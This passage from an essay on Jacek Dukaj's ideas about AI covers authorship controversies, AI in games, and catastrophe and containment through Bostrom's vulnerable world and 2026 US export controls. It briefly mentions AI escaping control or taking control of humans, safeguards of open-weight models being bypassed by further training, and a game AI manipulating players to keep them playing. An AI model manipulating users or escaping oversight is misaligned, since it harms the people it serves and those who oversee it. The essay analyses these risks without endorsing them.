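In May 2026, the Polish Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk said publicly that she uses language models in her work, mainly for research and to develop ideas. Radio Kraków's *"Kochana, rozwiń to pięknie". Tak dziś powstaje literatura?* takes its title from the request she described making, roughly "Darling, develop this beautifully". Her remarks caused controversy online, and some commenters insisted that literature should remain purely human work. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish Nobel literature laureate Tokarczuk sparks controversy after admitting using AI* (2026), the novelist Szczepan Twardoch wrote on Facebook, without naming her, that he would have to lose his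 mind to use a language model like that. Tokarczuk herself hardly sounded enthusiastic, and she mourned the passing of books that one person writes over months in solitude.

The critics objected to Tokarczuk's account of how she works, not to bad writing in her novels, so the author still matters to these readers at least. The case doesn't show how many readers agree with them, or whether any will stop buying her books. Not all the anger was about authorship. Charman, in *Why Olga Tokarczuk Is Wrong About AI*, connects the affair with the pirating of authors' work, over which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. A reader could object to the piracy without caring who wrote a given paragraph. The reaction might also have been milder if she wrote thrillers, since Charman notes that many people were disappointed because it was Tokarczuk, whose books are experimental and decidedly noncommercial.

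Dukaj can say that he predicted the anger, since his theory places it in the stage when people make a fetish of authenticity. But he gives no date by which that stage should end, so either indifference or continued outrage in thirty years would fit his theory.

On Radio Kraków, the literary scholar Krzysztof Zajas distinguished between using AI for research, where he sees it as a better search engine, and having it write whole paragraphs or chapters. In the second case, he would ask who wrote the book, "or what wrote it". He suspects that some popular novelists already produce books this way to stay on the market. If he is right and their readers are content, machines write well enough for that market. But this wouldn't show that authors don't matter, because those readers think a person wrote the books.

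Readers may forgive a novel for having no author, but they have another reason to want one in non-fiction, where they want somebody to answer for errors. Zawojski describes an example in *Wprowadzenie do rozmyślań o kulturze i sztuce w epoce AI*, the introduction to his 2025 book of essays on AI and art, *Cztery eseje o kulturze i sztuce w epoce AI*. Aleksandra Przegalińska and Tamilla Triantoro consulted ChatGPT, Bard and Claude while writing a book about working with AI. Zawojski found that they had cited an article as an example of AI creating art, although it describes turning existing paintings into sound, partly for people who cannot see them. He couldn't tell whether they or a chatbot had made the mistake.

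Zawojski, who wrote his own essays without a chatbot's help, also criticizes Dukaj in passing for having "evidently overlooked" the Prague-born philosopher Vilém Flusser, who had asked more than thirty years earlier whether writing has a future. Flusser's book came out in German in 1987 and in English, as *Does Writing Have a Future?*, in 2011. Flusser argued that writing in lines had taught people to think historically, one thing after another, and that newer codes would take over most of writing's functions. This is close to Dukaj's "thinking through writing".

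The remark is weak as a charge of unoriginality, because Dukaj himself says he borrowed every part of his theory. The bigger problem is that he misses a distinction Flusser could have given him. Flusser treated letters and numbers as different codes that were separating as numbers moved into computers. Dukaj counts both as writing, so he has trouble explaining why ledgers and proofs should share the fate of the novel.

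Dukaj expects writers to lose the motivation to write before machines replace them. A novel takes a person months or years, and a program might overtake the author in minutes just before the finish. He compares this with figurative painting, which he thinks photography displaced. Painters are still free to make family portraits, but he sees little point in it. Chess players, however, kept playing after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because they had never played in order to produce the best possible moves. Many novelists would say something similar about writing, though this is less comforting for those who need to sell their work.

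### Is a freer player a freer person?

In his Madeira interview of May 2026, Dukaj talked about AI as a tool for making games, not about ChatGPT or novelists who use it. He told Gamereactor that AI would help with two kinds of storytelling. One is linear, as in the cinema. In the other, which he prefers, players have as much freedom as possible and stories emerge from what they do in an open world. AI should let small studios build such worlds on much smaller budgets. Films and books can tell a linear story too, he said, but only games offer "this type of agency". (His own first game won't be much of an example. He describes *The Cathedral* as small and quite traditional, with a set path and a list of tasks.)

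Five years earlier he had listed computer games among the fictions in which people look for the agency they lack in life. The two statements are compatible. Someone who spends three evenings working out how to dam a river in a game plans, fails and tries again, which she wouldn't do while watching a Netflix series, but her job and rent stay the same. More freedom in the game makes it a better substitute for agency in life, and probably a more tempting one. Whether she is worse off depends on how she would otherwise have spent the evenings.

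It also depends on how the game uses AI. In a world with fixed rules, the river behaves the same way for every player, and the dam may collapse. A program that invents the story as she plays could learn what keeps her playing and make her plans always succeed. She would feel freer than ever while choosing among options the program had picked to suit its model of her, much like the master with his attentive servant. A studio that earns money from every extra hour of play has more reason to build this than one that sells a game once.

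Dukaj still wants to be the author of his own work. He said he founded the studio because so many people wanted to make games out of his work, and he preferred to do it himself rather than hand over "the power of creation" and lose control of the result. He also said his novel "Linia oporu" is about whether people could turn all of human experience into a game. If they did, games could no longer be a substitute for life. Someone who earns her living and meets her friends inside a game is making decisions about her own life there, so she has good reason to care who can change the rules.

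## Catastrophe, control and the replacement of humans

In his earlier essays on AI, Dukaj described people losing control while living comfortably. In *Uratować ludzkość czy zachować wartości?*, from December 2023, he turned to dangers that could kill them, and asked whether a democracy can deal with such dangers and remain a democracy. The essay begins with climate change and gets to AI about halfway through.

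### Sacrifices that voters won't make

A serious climate policy requires voters to accept a sacrifice now for the good of all humanity later, based on reasoning that most of them have to take on trust. The burden is also uneven, and some countries can improve their position during a crisis even if everyone is worse off in the end. Dukaj thinks people in the rich North can afford restraint and even gain status from it. For a farmer in India, the same appeal means staying poor while Northerners skip their second holiday of the year. The political system makes little difference to this conflict, since China, which has no democracy to suspend, wants growth as much as India does.

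Dukaj mentions two remedies, educating voters until they choose self-sacrifice and compensating the South with northern taxes, and considers both naive enough for a Hollywood film. He argues that education won't work because understanding climate change and AI requires thinking through writing, which the public finds harder every year. He says 99% of people don't make the effort. They could still believe the experts, but trust in authority has collapsed. Dukaj has some sympathy with the distrust, because wealth and influence really have become concentrated in a few hands, many of them in Silicon Valley.

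He gives no source for the 99% or for the yearly decline. Even if he is right about both, voters have sometimes accepted costly measures against a danger they couldn't see, such as the loss of the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and rich countries set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, which is more or less the second Hollywood remedy. Ozone was a much easier problem because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes soon became available, which suggests that the cost of a policy matters more than how well voters read charts.

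### The virus in the garage

Building an atomic bomb takes the resources of a state, but Dukaj wrote that a first-year chemistry student would soon be able to buy a simple genetic engineering kit online and, with AI's help, make a virus in a garage that could kill billions of people. He calls the question of how to stop such things the "containment problem". (Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had used the same term in *The Coming Wave* three months earlier, but Dukaj doesn't cite him.) Dukaj thinks AI itself is especially hard to contain because a program is pure information.

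Dukaj writes that the only sensible answers so far assume a world government with what amounts to totalitarian power, able to watch everyone on Earth and intervene anywhere at once. Humanity can therefore either give up its freedom or keep its traditional Western values and risk extinction, whether from an AI that escapes control or from one person with a virus. Giving up freedom would mean keeping voters away from the decisions of global technocrats and living as if in a Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen guard can watch any inmate. Dukaj calls this a tragic situation, as in Greek theatre, and doesn't choose a side.

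Dukaj's earlier work makes it hard to judge how much people would lose under the Panopticon. In *Sztuczna inteligencja*, he had argued that people would lose their agency anyway by following good advice. If that is true, the world government would be taking agency they were already giving up.

The essay ends by comparing chess with roulette. Societies used to face such choices separately. Some kept their values and usually perished with them, while others changed and survived. Now the whole species has to bet on one number. The comparison works for extinction and for a world government that nobody can remove, because neither can be undone. It works badly for anything milder, since people can tighten or relax rules later.

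### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Four years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) had compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he thinks humanity was lucky that it does. The thought experiment is close to Dukaj's contrast between the bomb and the virus, and Bostrom also describes a "High-tech Panopticon". But Dukaj doesn't mention him, and the shared panopticon image is weak evidence of influence, because writers on surveillance often use it.

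The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone abhors, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

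Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the destructive few, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter them. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon would be enough. This leads him to total surveillance. In his sketch, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and an officer looks at anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

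Bostrom also makes a distinction that Dukaj needed, between a weapon that one person can use and harm that builds up because millions of people have a reason to contribute to it, as with greenhouse gases. Emissions accumulate slowly, so a state can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape, but getting states to agree is hard. Almost every voter already wants the garage virus stopped and needs no charts to see why, but a single failure could be fatal.

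Dukaj combines these into one problem in which people must be both overruled and watched. But climate change doesn't require watching anybody around the clock, and voters might approve a Panopticon against home-made viruses in a referendum. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The voters themselves would then endanger freedom, and safety wouldn't require taking decisions away from them.

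Bostrom is also more cautious. He regards his hypothesis as an open question and gives no verdict on whether surveillance and world government would be worth their dangers. One danger is that a pernicious ideology could capture a world government, with no rival left to show people anything better. Dukaj treats giving up freedom as the option in which humanity loses its values but survives, so he doesn't allow for a world government that is itself the catastrophe.

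The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises people and so adds to the number who would like to see civilisation destroyed. A Panopticon might therefore produce some of the people it was built to catch. This is only a hypothesis, as his main illustration comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an astrophysicist invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death.

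Ćirković would also map possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. But a good map of the most dangerous technologies would also help people who would misuse them. Bostrom's story about the bomb suggests this difficulty, since the physicist Leo Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet about an easily made nuclear weapon without telling them why.

### Controls short of a Panopticon

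If smaller measures can contain dangerous technology, Dukaj's dilemma is much less severe. Bostrom lists several against engineered diseases, including background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. Governments could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Bostrom thinks such measures give only partial protection, but they would hinder Dukaj's student because he has to buy his materials from someone.

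Dukaj was right that expert knowledge would stop being scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often surpassed human experts in biology, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025). The student would still need materials and practical skill, which are harder to get than information. The same paper argues that regulations meant to prevent the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk.

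In 2026 the US government tried to control AI itself. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Meanwhile OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default.

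Executive Order 14409, also issued in June, called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the strongest models before release. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the legal site Just Security argued that the courts would have blocked a licensing scheme that had no basis in statute. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers the framework voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

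So one government made two leading models unavailable worldwide without having to monitor garages. It could do this because the "pure information" had never left the servers that Anthropic controlled. Customers could send questions to the program, but they didn't have a copy. Dukaj's argument about information overlooks the difference between using a model and having a copy of it. His worry about democracy looks more justified after 2026, because voters can't judge a framework they aren't allowed to read.

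He is also right about programs that people can copy. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the leading closed models by only months. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that users can bypass its safeguards, for instance by training it further. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* they put the performance gap at about 15%. So if a government restricts Anthropic or OpenAI to keep a dangerous ability from the public, a free model with the same ability may soon appear.

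Governments could restrict the free models too, but only where their laws apply. An August 2026 article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and would steer other countries towards Chinese models. A milder proposal in Tech Policy Press would extend risk review to open models without banning them, but developers abroad could ignore that too.

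This supports Dukaj's demand for worldwide rules, but the rules don't have to be totalitarian. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, which inspectors can find far more easily than a student in a garage. A treaty among the few countries that have such data centres could do much of what he wants a world government to do. Rivalry between those countries makes a treaty unlikely, but it makes a world government even less likely.

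Most of these controls only delay dangerous technologies. Bostrom advises using that time to develop protective technologies first, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The value of a six-month delay depends largely on whether someone builds the defence in that time.

### Subordinate, or replaced

In his debate with Dragan, probably held within weeks of the essay, Dukaj was more fatalistic. By TubeGraph's account, he was pessimistic about strong AI and expected it to leave humans subordinate to more intelligent beings. He said that some people await it like the coming of God, while others are terrified and try to delay it. He thinks only a catastrophe that returns humanity to the Stone Age can stop it.

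This is hard to reconcile with the essay. If only the collapse of civilisation can stop strong AI, a world government can't, and people who accepted the Panopticon would lose their freedom and end up subordinate anyway. Dukaj may mean that rival powers will never create such a government, not that it would fail. TubeGraph's summary of his undated interview includes a similar claim, not attributed to him, that states and corporations are too divided to unite, so technocrats will erode privacy without necessarily stopping dangerous technology. That outcome is worse than either side of his dilemma, because people give up their freedom without gaining safety. It also seems more likely than a working world government.

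Dukaj told Dragan that biological evolution had in effect ended for humans, because technology now changes them faster than natural selection does. According to TubeGraph, he considers it inevitable that people will alter their genome so deeply that they stop being *Homo sapiens* in the traditional sense. The gene therapy for sickle-cell disease that came up in the debate is a very small step in that direction, because patients don't pass the change in their blood stem cells on to their children. Natural selection continues as long as genes affect how many children people have, so technology may have overtaken evolution without ending it.

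Dragan expects artificial minds to replace humans altogether. He thinks people will learn to copy the brain in silicon before they can travel far into space, so space travellers won't be biological, and there may be no organisms left for genetic engineers to improve. This doesn't seem to trouble him. He observed that extinction is the rule for species, called himself irresponsible, and said he is driven by curiosity about physics and isn't interested in the good of humanity. His remark about extinction is true, but it doesn't justify indifference, just as the certainty of death is no reason to avoid doctors.

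One of the two men also said that AI may not remain a tool for long, because a disturbance could quickly put it in control of humans. The remark would fit Dukaj's theory of tools that become subjects, but TubeGraph doesn't attribute it to either speaker.

In the 2023 essay, Dukaj called AI an accelerator of science and said the next step would be AI that made discoveries on its own, by intuitive leaps to new scientific theories. Part of this has already happened. AI has made mathematical discoveries, including solutions to famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. New theories of nature are taking longer because, unlike proofs, they also have to survive experiments.

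Rapid progress doesn't make the result inevitable, though. The journalist Edwin Bendyk, who heads the Batory Foundation, a Polish civil society organisation, argued against technological determinism in an interview with Radio Kraków, without mentioning Dukaj. He relied on *Power and Progress*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson study about a thousand years of technical change and conclude that institutions determine how people use inventions. Bendyk's example is Henry Ford, who introduced the assembly line and also raised wages sharply so that his workers could buy what they made. Companies could likewise design AI to work with people instead of replacing them.

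Ford chose how to use the assembly line, but it spread anyway. He also had a reason to be generous, because he needed his workers and they had been quitting in large numbers. The owner of a factory without workers would have no such reason. Bendyk's argument is therefore more convincing about jobs than about strong AI, and he admits that he doesn't know whether AI is radically different from earlier inventions. His argument helps least with the garage virus, because institutions that guide almost everyone well can still fail to reach one person.

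It does apply to the companies that build the leading models, which are few and answer to governments. The US government got Fable 5 switched off in June 2026 and allowed it back within three weeks. Officials made both decisions, so at least some of what Dukaj considers unstoppable continues because people who could stop it prefer not to.
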